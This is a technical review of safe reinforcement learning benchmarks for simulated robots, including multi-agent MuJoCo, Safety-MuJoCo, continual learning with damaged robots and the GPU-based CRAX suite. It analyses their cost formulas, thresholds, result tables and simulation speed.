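Two cars that each drive sensibly can still collide at a junction if neither driver knows about the other. Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, use this example to explain why safe agents also need to coordinate. They model the problem as a constrained Markov game, which is a CMDP with several agents. The agents share one reward, but each agent $i$ can have several costs of its own, numbered $j$, each with its own threshold:

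$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J^{\,i}_{j}(\pi)\le d^{\,i}_{j}\quad\text{for every } i \text{ and } j.$$

In this model, an agent's cost at any step depends on the current state and that agent's own action. Other agents can affect that cost only later, by changing the state. For example, a car that runs a red light may not endanger anyone at that moment, but it can disrupt traffic in a way that soon endangers someone.

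Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, the first of two suites that Gu and colleagues released, divides a single robot's joints among several policies. In 4x2-Ant, four agents control two joints each, so every leg has its own policy. Gu and colleagues have in mind modular robots, which people can assemble differently for different jobs. Their second suite, Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite, divides up robot arms in the same way. Each agent observes only part of the scene, and they argue that such a system could keep working if some joints lost contact with the rest.

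| Task | Example of a split | When the cost is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ant in a corridor | 4 agents with 2 joints each | The torso is within 1.8 metres of a wall, or the robot has toppled over |
| HalfCheetah with a moving obstacle | 2 agents with 3 joints each | The torso is within 9 metres of the obstacle |
| Lifting or stacking blocks with an arm | 8 agents with 1 control each | The gripper is within 0.02 metres of the table |
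| Putting a peg in a hole with two arms | 2 agents with 7 joints each | The peg enters an unsafe area |

All these rules depend on the position of the torso, the gripper or the peg, which the agents move together. As printed, the formulas therefore give every agent the same cost at the same moment, although the formal model allows the costs to differ. The team is safe or unsafe as a whole, so no agent ever has to give something up to protect another. The tasks test whether several policies can coordinate one body, but not what happens when agents' safety requirements conflict, which would matter more for cars at a junction.

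A third suite, Safe Multi-Agent Isaac Gym, also uses the two robot hands. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) describes tasks in which different agents control different parts of the hands and the cost depends on one finger's range of motion, much as it does in Safety-DexterousHands. The agents' roles are less equal here, because presumably only one of them moves the finger that can incur a cost.

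These suites do not have difficulty levels like Safety Gym's. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes numbered variants of the MuJoCo tasks, but the numbers refer to different wall layouts.

### How well the teams do

Gu, Kuba and colleagues also introduced two algorithms for these tasks. MACPO extends CPO to several agents, and MAPPO-Lagrangian does the same for PPO-Lagrangian. In both, the agents update their policies one at a time in a random order, and each agent takes the earlier updates into account. For an idealised version of this procedure, the researchers prove that a team that starts safe stays safe after every update and that its reward never falls. The algorithms they ran use approximations, so the proof does not extend to them.

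In experiments with five seeds, both algorithms started with unsafe policies and soon brought the cost close to zero. No method earned more reward than HAPPO, a multi-agent algorithm that ignores cost.

Safety-Gymnasium tests the same algorithms on eight tasks with a speed limit and the usual cost threshold of 25. This table gives average reward first and average cost second. MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, ignores the cost.

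| Robot and number of agents | MAPPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | MACPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 2 | 4,260 / 894 | 2,423 / 0.0 | 2,169 / 3.4 |
| Ant, 4 | 4,309 / 950 | 2,171 / 0.0 | 2,172 / 0.2 |
| HalfCheetah, 2 | 5,058 / 976 | 1,751 / 0.3 | 2,470 / 32.1 |
| HalfCheetah, 6 | 5,062 / 981 | 1,439 / 0.6 | 1,831 / 9.3 |
| Hopper, 3 | 2,115 / 565 | 1,002 / 0.0 | 461 / 25.8 |
| Humanoid, 2 | 975 / 159 | 527 / 21.0 | 512 / 32.5 |
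| Swimmer, 2 | 39.9 / 102 | 27.9 / 59.7 | −4.0 / 20.8 |
| Walker2d, 2 | 2,691 / 575 | 1,619 / 0.3 | 714 / 30.2 |

MAPPO-Lagrangian met the cost threshold in seven of the eight tasks. MACPO met it in only four, but never exceeded it by much. MAPPO-Lagrangian failed on Swimmer, where its cost was more than twice the threshold. The developers' main results table omits Swimmer, so this failure appears only in the appendix.

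MAPPO-Lagrangian was far more cautious than necessary in most tasks. Its cost was below 1 in six of the eight, and it lost a lot of reward. In the same study, PPO-Lagrangian reached a reward of 3,025 at zero cost when a single policy controlled the whole HalfCheetah. MAPPO-Lagrangian reached 1,751 with two agents and 1,439 with six. Dividing the body among agents probably explains some of this loss, but it may not explain all of it, because the multi-agent runs also used different settings for the Lagrange multiplier.

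The Humanoid result looks safe mainly because the episodes were short. The robot earns a fixed reward for each step it stays upright, so a total reward of 527 suggests that it fell after about 100 steps. If it did, a cost of 21 means that it broke the speed limit in about a fifth of its steps, a far higher share than the threshold allows over a full episode.

### The robot's own condition

*Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024) introduced Safety-MuJoCo, a benchmark meant to cover damage to the robot itself, which a speed limit does not. In five of its eight tasks, a robot walks, hops or runs. In one, a humanoid stands up, and in the other two, an arm reaches for a target or pushes an object. The researchers write that the benchmark considers both speed and the robot's health, for example whether the robot falls or its joints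 exceed their limits.

The cost formulas in their appendix only partly match this description. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the cost is

$$c_t=\alpha_c\sum_i a_{i,t}^2+h_t,$$

where $a_{i,t}$ is the command to motor $i$ and $\alpha_c$ is a weight. The health term $h_t$ is 0 if the robot's height, its angle and the rest of its state are within set ranges, and 1 if they are not. Humanoid has a similar formula, but its health term checks only the height. The other six tasks have no such term. Walker, Ant, Reacher and Pusher have a cost only for large motor commands, so when Walker falls over, the fall itself adds nothing to the cost. The stand-up task adds a term for forces on the body. HalfCheetah's cost is the difference between its height and a target height, although the text beside the formula describes a cost for going too fast. None of the eight formulas includes speed.

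The usual MuJoCo running tasks subtract a penalty for large motor commands from the reward, and Safety-MuJoCo mostly moves a similar penalty to the cost. Limiting these commands is reasonable because they use energy and may wear out a robot, but a robot that keeps them small can still fall on someone. The benchmark therefore tests whether an algorithm can handle a separate cost, but it tests little about safety.

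The thresholds are also hard to interpret. Gu and colleagues set them at 40 for Walker and Reacher and at 1,200 for the stand-up task. Since the costs are not counts of unsafe steps, readers cannot tell from these numbers how often a robot may do something dangerous. The paper describes one version of each task, with no difficulty levels.

Gu and colleagues used the benchmark to test an algorithm called PCRPO. When the policy change that would most improve the reward conflicts with the one that would most reduce the cost, PCRPO removes the conflicting part of each and averages what remains. On Walker and the stand-up task, it earned more reward at a lower cost than CRPO, an older method that switches between improving the reward and reducing the cost. The researchers ignored the cost for the first 640,000 steps to encourage exploration, which is harmless in simulation but would be a bad way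 to train a physical robot.

### Losing a leg during training

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) introduces three benchmarks in which the robot or its task changes during training. It gives the example of a Mars rover, which would have to cope with unfamiliar ground and gradually failing parts, but should not have to relearn how to drive on ground it had already crossed. Neural networks often get worse at an old task while they learn a new one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Coursey and colleagues wanted to know whether safe behaviour is forgotten in the same way.

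Two of the benchmarks modify Safety-Gymnasium's velocity tasks and keep their speed limits. In Damaged HalfCheetah, the robot trains for 1 million steps with both legs, then 1 million without its back leg, then 1 million with both again. The full sequence has eight phases, including two without the front leg. The researchers delete the leg from the simulated body, so commands to its motors do nothing. Damaged Ant follows the same sequence, but the robot loses both front legs or both back legs at a time.

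In Safe Continual World, a robot arm learns to close a faucet, push a button and close a drawer, training for 2 million steps on each, and then repeats all three. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its goal. The cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees, so it is 0 when the mug is upright and 90 when the mug is on its side.

This is one of the few costs in these suites that measures how bad a mistake is, but it also depends heavily on when the mistake happens. If the arm knocks the mug flat at step 100 of a 500-step episode and leaves it there, the cost is about 36,000. If it does so at step 400, the cost is about 9,000, although the same amount of coffee spills.

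Coursey and colleagues tested eight algorithms with five seeds each. Some were safe algorithms from earlier benchmarks, and others used elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method for reducing forgetting. After each task, EWC estimates how important every weight in the network was for that task. It then adds a penalty to the training objective for changing the important ones:

$$\sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2}\,F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{*})^2.$$

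Here $\theta_i$ is a weight, $\theta_i^{*}$ is its value at the end of the earlier task, and $F_i$ is its estimated importance. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and is not a Lagrange multiplier. Safe EWC, one of two new algorithms, uses this penalty and, for safety, subtracts five times the cost from the reward.

In the results below, forgetting is the performance an agent loses between leaving a task and returning to it, as a fraction of what it gained by training. The costs are totals from training, so readers cannot compare them with a per-episode threshold.

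| Algorithm | HalfCheetah: reward | Forgetting | Total cost | Robot arm: success rate | Forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 | 89% | 0.44 | 112,210 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 | 88% | 0.37 | 130,253 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 | 85% | 0.56 | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,554 | 0.28 | 831 | 12% | 0.03 | 55,758 |
| PPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.24 | 577 | 1% | −0.62 | 18,057 |
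| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 | 14% | 0.07 | 25,014 |

On HalfCheetah, Safe EWC had the lowest cost and earned slightly more reward than the other safe algorithms. But its cost varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 452) that its lead over CPO means little. The result on Ant is clearer. Safe EWC had a total cost of 312, compared with 801 for PPO-PID, and the two earned practically the same reward.

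The fixed penalty suits these two tasks unusually well. HalfCheetah's reward per step roughly equals its speed, so with a penalty of 5, the robot would earn more reward by breaking the limit of 3.21 metres per second only if it ran faster than about 8.2 metres per second. The intact robot ran slower than that with PPO in Safety-Gymnasium's study. The damaged robot may rarely have reached the limit, since PPO's average reward of 2,079 implies a speed of only about 2 metres per second.

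With the mug, the same weight of 5 probably made the penalty far too large. A mug on its side subtracts 450 from the reward at every step, and Safe EWC completed only 14% of its tasks. PPO-Lagrangian and PPO-PID did even worse. Their low forgetting scores don't show that they retained skills, because an agent can't forget how to close a drawer if it never learned. CPO was the only safe algorithm that did the tasks reliably, but its total cost was still more than half of PPO's.

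CPO also showed the kind of forgetting the researchers were looking for. Its cost rose sharply when the task changed from the faucet to the button, although the rule about the mug stayed the same. The cost rose again when the button task returned later in the sequence, so CPO had apparently forgotten what it had learned there about avoiding the mug. Safe EWC's cost didn't jump in this way, but it also did much less with the arm.

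The second new algorithm, CF-EWC, lets the network forget more of the weights it used during unsafe behaviour. This did not make the agents safer. On Ant, its total cost was 11,209, compared with 11,062 for ordinary EWC. Coursey and colleagues conclude that future methods need to preserve safe behaviour explicitly, because discarding unsafe behaviour isn't enough.

These benchmarks have no difficulty levels, and they are easier than the rover example in some ways. The changes are sudden, and the algorithms are given the timing of each one, whereas a real rover would first have to detect that a wheel was failing. The researchers also chose easier tasks for the arm, because their algorithms could not reliably learn most of the original ten, even without the mug.

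## CRAX (2026): eight tasks simulated on a GPU

CRAX goes back to undamaged robots and mostly familiar tasks, but simulates them on a graphics processor. Tomilin and colleagues at Eindhoven University of Technology built it on MJX. According to MuJoCo's documentation, MJX runs on Nvidia and AMD graphics processors, Apple's chips and Google's machine-learning chips (TPUs). In the developers' own test, CRAX ran about a hundred times as fast as Safety-Gymnasium.

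This speed lets agents train for far longer, so Tomilin and colleagues made the tasks harder. Their Goal and Push tasks have more goals and a denser mix of hazards, inside a walled arena. Because of these changes, scores on these tasks are not comparable with Safety-Gymnasium's.

Like CRAX, *mjx-safety-gym* is a safety suite that runs on MJX. Its PyPI page describes it as an open-source version of OpenAI's Safety Gym that runs on GPUs.

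### The robots and what they do

CRAX has eight robot bodies, and its main study uses five of them:

| Robot | Controls | Tasks in the main study |
|---|---|---|
| Point, a sphere on the floor | 2 | Goal, Push, Circle |
| Reacher, a flat arm with two links | 2 | Reach |
| Hopper, with one leg | 3 | None |
| Walker2d, with two legs | 6 | Pathway |
| HalfCheetah, with two legs | 6 | None |
| Ant, with four legs | 8 | None |
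| Spider, with six legs | 12 | Lift |
| Humanoid | 17 | Velocity, Height |

Goal, Circle and Velocity work much as they do in Safety-Gymnasium. In Push, the goal moves at the higher levels, so the robot has to anticipate where the goal will be. The box passes through hazards freely, and only the robot can incur a cost.

The other four tasks are new to this family of suites. In Height, the humanoid has to move forwards under a low ceiling. In Pathway, a legged robot has to walk along a path without stepping on certain patches of ground. In Reach, the arm has to touch a target without passing over flat hazards. In Lift, the spider has to walk while keeping some of its feet off the floor, which resembles walking with damaged legs, except that the legs still work.

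The developers count eight tasks, but they also describe a ninth, Button, which the study leaves out.

The navigation tasks also support Ant, Spider and Humanoid, but the study uses only Point for them. It does not test legged robots among hazards, the combination on which most algorithms failed in Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium.

### Which costs grow with the mistake

Some of the costs measure how bad a mistake is, and others only record that it happened:

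| Task | Cost at each step | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, solid hazard | $3$ for each hazard the robot touches | Fixed |
| Goal, open cylinder | $2\max(0,\;1-d/r)$ for each hazard | Grows towards the centre |
| Velocity | $w$ if $v>\tau$, otherwise $0$ | Fixed |
| Height | $w\max(0,\;h-h_{\max})/0.08$ | Grows with height |
| Pathway | $\beta\max(0,\;1-d_f/r)^2$ for each hazard, plus $5$ for a fall | Grows towards the centre |
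| Lift | $\beta$ for each forbidden foot on the floor | Fixed for each foot |

$d$ is the robot's distance from the centre of a hazard with radius $r$, and $d_f$ is the nearest foot's distance from that centre. The robot's speed is $v$ and the speed limit is $\tau$. In Height, $h$ is the height of the robot's centre of mass and $h_{\max}$ is the ceiling. The factors $w$ and $\beta$ are adjustable weights, and the numbers are default settings.

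In Goal, the robot can pass through open hazards but not solid ones. It incurs a cost of 2 at the centre of an open cylinder, 1 halfway to the edge, and 0 at the edge. Open cubes, which appear at level 3, have the same cost everywhere inside. Costs from several hazards add up, whereas Safety Gym caps the total at 1 per step.

At the default settings, a robot therefore reaches a cost of 25 after a little more than eight steps of touching one solid hazard, so an average cost of 25 no longer means 25 unsafe steps. Brushing against a solid hazard still adds as much cost as crashing into it at full speed.

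Pathway's formula adds more cost the closer a foot is to the centre of a patch. With $\beta=1$, a foot halfway between the edge and the centre adds 0.25, and a foot on the centre adds 1. A fall adds 5 once and ends the episode. This penalty is strangely low, since a robot that fell in every episode and did nothing else wrong would have an average cost of 5, far below the threshold of 25.

Velocity also has an optional graded version, $w\max(0, v-\tau)$, in which the cost grows with the excess speed.

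### What each difficulty level changes

| Task | What changes | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Hazards | 12 open | 8 open, 8 solid | 12 open, 8 solid |
| Push | Speed of the goal | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Circle | Boundaries and hazards | 2 sides, no hazards | 4 sides, 1 hazard | 4 sides, 2 hazards |
| Velocity | Speed limit, relative to a baseline | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Height | Ceiling, in metres | 1.30 | 1.15 | 1.00 |
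| Pathway | Largest gap between hazards, in metres | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Reach | Hazards | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Lift | Forbidden feet | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Push is the only task whose levels make the job harder without changing the safety requirement. PPO's average cost still rose from 228 at level 1 to 461 at level 3, presumably because a robot that chases a moving goal crosses more hazards.

CRAX's level 1 speed limits for all five running robots equal Safety-Gymnasium's to two decimal places, including 2.62 metres per second for Ant and 1.41 for Humanoid. Safety-Gymnasium set its limits at half of PPO's top speed, so CRAX's three levels are roughly 50%, 37.5% and 25% of the speed of the agent that Safety-Gymnasium's developers trained. Level 1 is therefore about as strict as the older benchmark, although the CRAX paper describes the baseline for its limits as the speed of an unconstrained agent, which would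 make level 1 very lenient.

Circle's boundaries are also stricter than they look. The robot earns the most reward on a circle with a radius of 1.5. At level 1, boundaries at ±1.125 leave 46% of that circle out of bounds. At level 2, the boundaries form a square whose corners are 1.485 from the centre, so the entire circle lies outside it.

PPO, which ignores the boundaries, had average costs of 45.0, 98.8 and 99.4 at the three levels. These figures fit a robot that follows the circle for all 1,000 steps of an episode only if each step outside the boundaries adds 0.1 to the cost, but the list of default settings gives 1. If the experiments used 0.1, a cost threshold of 25 lets the robot spend a quarter of its time outside the boundaries, ten times the share that Safety Gym allows inside hazards.

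Episodes also vary in length, from 200 steps in Reach and 500 in Lift to 2,000 in Push, Pathway and Velocity, but the same threshold applies to all of them.

### The main study

Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO and seven safe methods for 500 million steps each, 50 times as long as the usual run with Point in Safety Gym. They used ten seeds and a cost threshold of 25.

Five of the safe methods were mentioned earlier: PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID, FOCOPS, P3O and CRPO. The sixth, PPO-Cost, subtracts the cost from the reward with a fixed weight of 1. The seventh, PPO-Sauté, adds to the observation how much more cost the agent may incur in the episode, and penalizes the agent once that amount runs out.

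The developers rewrote all of these in JAX, the library behind MJX, with some help from AI coding assistants, and checked them against reference implementations. Three versions of CPO gave very different results on Humanoid in Safety-Gymnasium, so a method's score here depends partly on how it was coded.

These are some of the results, with reward first and average episodic cost second:

| Task and level | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | P3O | FOCOPS | CRPO |
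|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | 36.6 / 100.4 | 34.3 / 24.9 | 33.6 / 25.2 | 37.2 / 25.1 | 33.2 / 24.8 |
| Goal 2 | 30.0 / 97.3 | 16.7 / 7.3 | 64.1 / 23.4 | 73.3 / 24.6 | 18.9 / 26.1 |
| Push 1 | 64.5 / 227.7 | 26.6 / 17.6 | 47.7 / 26.7 | 64.3 / 24.4 | 17.3 / 25.0 |
| Velocity 1 | 5,376 / 1,153 | 2,443 / 12.0 | 1,626 / 19.3 | 228 / 3.1 | 2,824 / 29.0 |
| Pathway 1 | 8,262 / 15.0 | 8,974 / 16.6 | 9,137 / 16.2 | 877 / 6.2 | 1,147 / 7.3 |
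| Height 1 | 5,230 / 20.2 | 2,793 / 6.4 | 2,329 / 6.9 | 2,564 / 6.4 | 1,847 / 4.9 |
| Lift 3 | 15.6 / 135.9 | 0.0 / 1.4 | 0.1 / 1.4 | 0.0 / 1.3 | 0.0 / 1.1 |

Tomilin and colleagues conclude that no method dominates. Across the 24 combinations of task and level, P3O had the highest safe reward most often, in 8, but it was safe in only 71%. FOCOPS had the highest safe reward in 6 and was safe in 83%. PPO-Lagrangian had the highest safe reward in just 2 but was safe in 96%, failing only on Circle at level 1, where its cost was 25.3.

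PPO-Sauté was the least safe of the seven. On Goal at level 1, it had a cost of 94, almost as high as PPO's. Its behaviour depends heavily on how much it discounts later costs. With a different discount factor, it was safe but earned no reward.

### A cost of 25.1 fails

On the Goal task at level 1, FOCOPS earned a reward of 37.2 at a cost of 25.1, and PPO-Lagrangian earned 34.3 at a cost of 24.9. PPO-Lagrangian wins because FOCOPS exceeds the cost limit, but a difference of 0.2 in total cost over 1,000 steps wouldn't matter to anyone choosing a controller.

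Results this close to the threshold are common because Lagrangian methods steer the cost towards it, and which side they end up on is a matter of chance. The reported costs also come from training episodes, in which the policy still adds random variation to its actions. Unlike Safety Gym's scoring rule, the counts for CRAX don't account for noise.

The following table shows how the same agents score if a method counts as safe at a cost of up to 26.

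| Method | Safe, of 24 | Highest safe reward | Safe at 26 | Highest safe reward at 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23 | 2 | 24 | 1 |
| FOCOPS | 20 | 6 | 22 | 5 |
| PPO-PID | 19 | 1 | 22 | 1 |
| P3O | 17 | 8 | 19 | 8 |
| CRPO | 14 | 3 | 19 | 5 |
| PPO-Cost | 12 | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| PPO-Sauté | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| PPO | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

CRPO gains the most, going from 14 safe results to 19, and ties FOCOPS on wins. Two of its failures have a printed cost of exactly 25.0, which the CMDP definition would accept, although the unrounded figures may be slightly higher. P3O stays first on wins, and the results for PPO-Cost and PPO-Sauté don't change because both fail by wide margins. The conclusion that no method dominates still holds, but the order of the methods in the middle of the ranking doesn't mean much.

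The bottom row is a slightly poor result for the safe methods. PPO does not take the cost into account, yet it had the highest safe reward in as many cases as PPO-Lagrangian did.

### Thresholds that PPO already meets

PPO did best in those two cases because it met the cost threshold without being constrained to. At level 1, its cost was 15.0 on Pathway and 20.2 on Height. It also met the threshold on Pathway at level 2, with a cost of 21.8.

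These three cases still test whether a safe method interferes when PPO already meets the cost threshold. An ideal method would earn as much reward as PPO. On Height at level 1, PPO-Lagrangian earned 47% less than PPO and CRPO earned 65% less. Both finished with costs of about 5 or 6, so they gave up a lot of reward for safety that the threshold did not require. On Pathway at level 1, PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and PPO-Sauté earned slightly more than PPO, while FOCOPS earned about a tenth as much as PPO.

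One possible cause is how the developers adapted the threshold. Their methods update the multiplier or penalty by comparing the average cost per step with 25 divided by the full episode length. In Velocity, where episodes last 2,000 steps, that limit is 0.0125 per step. If a humanoid falls after 100 steps with a total cost of 3, the scoring rule counts it as safe because its episodic cost is far below 25. But its cost per step is 0.03, more than twice the limit, so the algorithm keeps raising the penalty. An agent that has not yet learned to stay upright could get stuck this way.

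That would not explain the caution on Height if the humanoid completes its episodes there. A simpler explanation is that the humanoid exceeded the ceiling early in training, the penalty rose, and it moved cautiously from then on.

### Safe, but barely moving

FOCOPS did very well with the two simplest bodies. With Point on Push at level 1, it matched PPO's reward almost exactly and cut the cost from 228 to 24. But with Walker2d, Humanoid in Velocity, and Spider, it never got more than 11% of PPO's reward at any level. On Pathway, its costs were between 6.2 and 6.8, about what a robot would incur by stepping on a few patches and then falling.

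All nine of those results count as safe. With Height at level 3, where FOCOPS earned a tenth of PPO's reward, they make up half of FOCOPS's 20 safe results. Its 83% safety rate is therefore much less impressive than it sounds, because some of these robots appear to be safe mainly by failing at the task. The same applies to CRPO on Pathway, where it earned 6% to 14% of PPO's reward.

Height has a similar problem. The reward at each step is the forward speed plus 1, minus a small penalty for large motor commands. A humanoid that lay still under the ceiling would collect nearly 1,000 in an episode. PPO-PID earned 1,087 at level 2, which implies that it hardly moved forward. The reward also does not require the robot to crouch, so crawling would score just as well.

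Lift at level 3 is the extreme case. Only the spider's two middle feet may touch the floor, so it has to balance on them side by side. The five methods that met the threshold all earned a reward of 0.1 or less. The three methods that got the spider to walk, including PPO, earned between 15.6 and 17.5, at costs between 107 and 136. P3O wins here because it earned 0.1, while the other four methods that met the threshold earned 0.0.

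Policies with a useful reward do exist within this cost threshold, but none of the seven methods found one. The safe agents had costs of only 1 to 2, so they used little of what the threshold allows. The same crude calculation used for Safety-Gymnasium shows what is possible. If the robot runs PPO-Sauté's policy, with a reward of 17.0 and a cost of 107.2, in 22.4% of episodes and FOCOPS's policy in the rest, the average cost is 25 and the average reward is about 3.8, which is 38 times the winner's reward. This calculation does not show whether a spider can actually walk on two feet.

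### PPO is not an upper limit on reward

On Goal at level 2, PPO, which ignores the cost, earned a reward of 30.0, while FOCOPS and P3O, which try to limit the cost, earned 73.3 and 64.1. PPO should have earned at least as much as they did, because it had no cost limit to meet. FOCOPS also earned about twice as much as at level 1, although level 2 has more obstacles.

At level 2 of this task, PPO, PPO-Cost, PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and CRPO earned rewards between 17 and 30, while PPO-Sauté, P3O and FOCOPS earned between 61 and 73. The same two groups appear at level 3. PPO-Sauté's result is strange because its cost of 127 means it was barely limiting unsafe behavior. Its reward and cost were similar to PPO's at level 1, yet it earned twice as much as PPO at level 2. Different versions of the environment or different training settings would explain the split better than any merit of the three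 methods. If so, FOCOPS's win at level 2 is very weak evidence that it is a better method.

An earlier version of the CRAX paper has almost exactly the same scores for levels 2 and 3 but different ones for level 1, so the developers presumably repeated only the level 1 experiments. On Reach at level 1, PPO's cost rose from 41.5 to 84.8 between versions, and PPO-Lagrangian's reward fell from 197 to 100. PPO now has a higher cost with four hazards than with seven (84.8 against 74.1), which makes little sense if the levels differ only in the number of hazards. The level 1 scores are probably sound for comparing methods with each other, but may not be comparable with scores at the other levels.

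PPO's scores also offer a rough check on chance. In six of the tasks, the levels change the cost and leave the reward practically alone, so PPO is doing the same job each time:

| Task | PPO reward, level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 206 | 204 | 206 |
| Circle | 127 | 127 | 128 |
| Lift | 16.8 | 17.0 | 15.6 |
| Pathway | 8,262 | 10,434 | 11,025 |
| Height | 5,230 | 3,532 | 3,868 |
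| Velocity | 5,376 | 5,966 | 2,583 |

The first three are very stable, but the humanoid's are not. In Velocity, PPO's reward for the humanoid at level 3 is less than half its reward at level 2, although both are supposed to describe the same unconstrained humanoid. PPO-Lagrangian earned 844 at level 3, which is 33% of PPO's reward at that level but only 14% of PPO's reward at level 2.

With better training, a safe method can also earn a higher reward than PPO. On Push at level 1, PPO-Lagrangian reached a reward of 81.2 and a cost of 24.9 when the developers changed one setting, compared with a reward of 64.5 for PPO in the main study.

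### Other thresholds and other starting points

Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO-Lagrangian with thresholds of 15 and 35, and it adapted to both in every task. Lowering the threshold from 25 to 15 reduced reward considerably more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it. Spoor and colleagues had found a similar pattern on Safety-Gymnasium's circle task.

CRAX tests two other ways of training agents for the hard levels. In curriculum learning, the agent starts on easier levels and moves up. In what the paper calls safety transfer, the agent first learns the task without any constraint, then trains with the constraint added.

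Neither the curriculum nor transfer helped on Goal. On Reach, the curriculum improved every method except PPO-PID, but with transfer every method except FOCOPS exceeded the cost threshold. The curriculum also helped on Pathway and Height, while transfer helped only on Pathway. On Pathway, agents that faced the constraint from the start had become too cautious, while agents that had first learned to walk made better use of the cost they were allowed.

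The Pathway result supports the explanation suggested for Doggo in Safety Gym, that a penalty can make standing still attractive before the robot knows how to walk. But the Reach result shows the opposite danger, that an agent may not unlearn the direct route once it has learned to take it.

### Cameras, and the cost of learning

In the main study, the policy receives exact measurements. For Point, these are 62 numbers, including lidar-like readings for the goal and the hazards and compass readings of their directions. In separate experiments, the policy instead receives one 64-by-64-pixel colour image, which a small image-processing network condenses into 1,024 numbers. Tomilin and colleagues conclude that learning safe policies from images remains largely unsolved.

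The robot receives a single still image, which doesn't show how fast anything is moving. It would have to brake before reaching a hazard without seeing its own speed, and it could not tell which way a moving goal was heading. Several consecutive frames would supply this information. Some of the difficulty may therefore come from the choice of input rather than from recognising hazards or from the safety methods.

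The CRAX developers do at least log reward and cost from the training episodes every million steps. The total cost becomes very large over long runs. An agent that averaged a cost of exactly 25 per 1,000-step episode throughout training would accumulate 12.5 million over 500 million steps. PPO on Goal, at about 100 per episode, would accumulate about 50 million.

Safe methods can also be unsafe early in training. PPO-Lagrangian starts with a multiplier of zero, so at first it behaves like PPO. If its first batch of episodes averages a cost of 100 over 1,000 steps, it exceeds the limit of 25 by 0.075 per step. With the developers' step size of 3, the multiplier rises to 0.225, and many more batches may pass before the cost falls to the limit.

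### Does CRAX behave like Safety-Gymnasium?

Tomilin and colleagues checked one CRAX task against the older Safety-Gymnasium suite. They chose Ant with a speed limit because both suites use the same body and limit, 2.62 metres per second. They ran OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian with its default settings on Safety-Gymnasium and their own version on CRAX. Both used 1,000-step episodes, a cost threshold of 25, 2 million training steps and ten seeds.

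Both agents ended with a reward of almost 3,000 and a cost that oscillated around 25. They got there differently:

- The CRAX agent stopped improving after about 1 million steps, and the Safety-Gymnasium agent after about 1.9 million.
- The CRAX agent overshot the cost threshold by less.
- At the start of training, the Safety-Gymnasium agent had a reward of about −175 and the CRAX agent about −10. OmniSafe's PPO can choose motor commands larger than the motors accept, and the reward formula penalises the full command. The version in CRAX keeps its commands within range.

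The developers call this a sanity check and do not claim that a training step is equivalent in both suites. The two programs differ in network size and optimiser settings, and MJX handles contacts differently from ordinary MuJoCo.

The check is also fairly easy to pass, because quite different algorithms earned about the same reward on this task in Safety-Gymnasium's results. A serious fault in the simulation of the legs would probably have shown up, but a subtle one might not have. The check covers none of the hazards, boxes or forbidden feet that make up the rest of the suite.

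## Why simulation speed limits the experiments

Each result in these suites comes from a training run of millions of environment steps, and researchers usually have to repeat the run with other seeds and settings, and across several tasks and algorithms. In a suite such as Safety-Gymnasium, the simulator is usually the slowest part of this work, so its speed largely determines how many runs a research group can complete.

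### Where the time goes

Safety-Gymnasium simulates its robots on the computer's main processor (CPU), while the neural networks usually run on a graphics processor (GPU). Training then repeats these stages:

1. The policy network computes an action for every copy of the environment.
2. The computer moves the actions from the GPU to the CPU.
3. The CPU simulates the motion, which includes finding contacts and solving for their forces. One environment step often covers several physics steps.
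4. The suite's own code works out the reward, the cost and the observation, including any lidar readings.
5. If the policy uses a camera, the computer renders an image.
6. The observations go back to the GPU.
7. After a batch of steps, the algorithm updates its networks.

MuJoCo's developers note that moving data between the CPU and GPU can slow reinforcement learning, even when the CPU has fast cores. CRAX avoids these transfers by running every stage on the GPU in one compiled program.

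Safety-Gymnasium seems to spend most of its time on work other than physics, such as computing observations and coordinating many copies of the environment. When MuJoCo's developers timed a single simulated humanoid, a 64-core CPU ran 1.8 million physics steps per second, about twice the 950,000 that an Nvidia A100 GPU ran with MJX. Even at ten physics steps per environment step, the CPU's speed would allow 180,000 environment steps per second. In the CRAX developers' test, however, Safety-Gymnasium never exceeded 20,000 environment steps per second on a 72-core CPU. The comparison is rough because the scenes and machines differ.

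Updating the networks takes a small part of the training time when the networks are small. Tomilin and colleagues measured 621,000 steps per second for a complete PPO training run on CRAX's Reach task, or 1.6 microseconds per step for simulation and learning together. At 20,000 steps per second, Safety-Gymnasium needs 50 microseconds per step for simulation alone, so updates like those in CRAX would add at most about 3% to the time per step. A policy that processes images needs a larger network, so its updates would take a larger share of the time.

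### The speed test

Tomilin and colleagues compared the two suites on one machine with a 72-core CPU and a single Nvidia H100 data-centre GPU. They used three level 1 tasks that both suites have: Goal with Point, running under a speed limit with Ant, and the same running task with Humanoid.

| | Safety-Gymnasium | CRAX |
|---|---|---|
| With few parallel copies | Faster | Slower |
| Highest throughput, in steps per second | 3,000 to 20,000, depending on the task | About 340,000 with Humanoid, about 1 million on the other two tasks |
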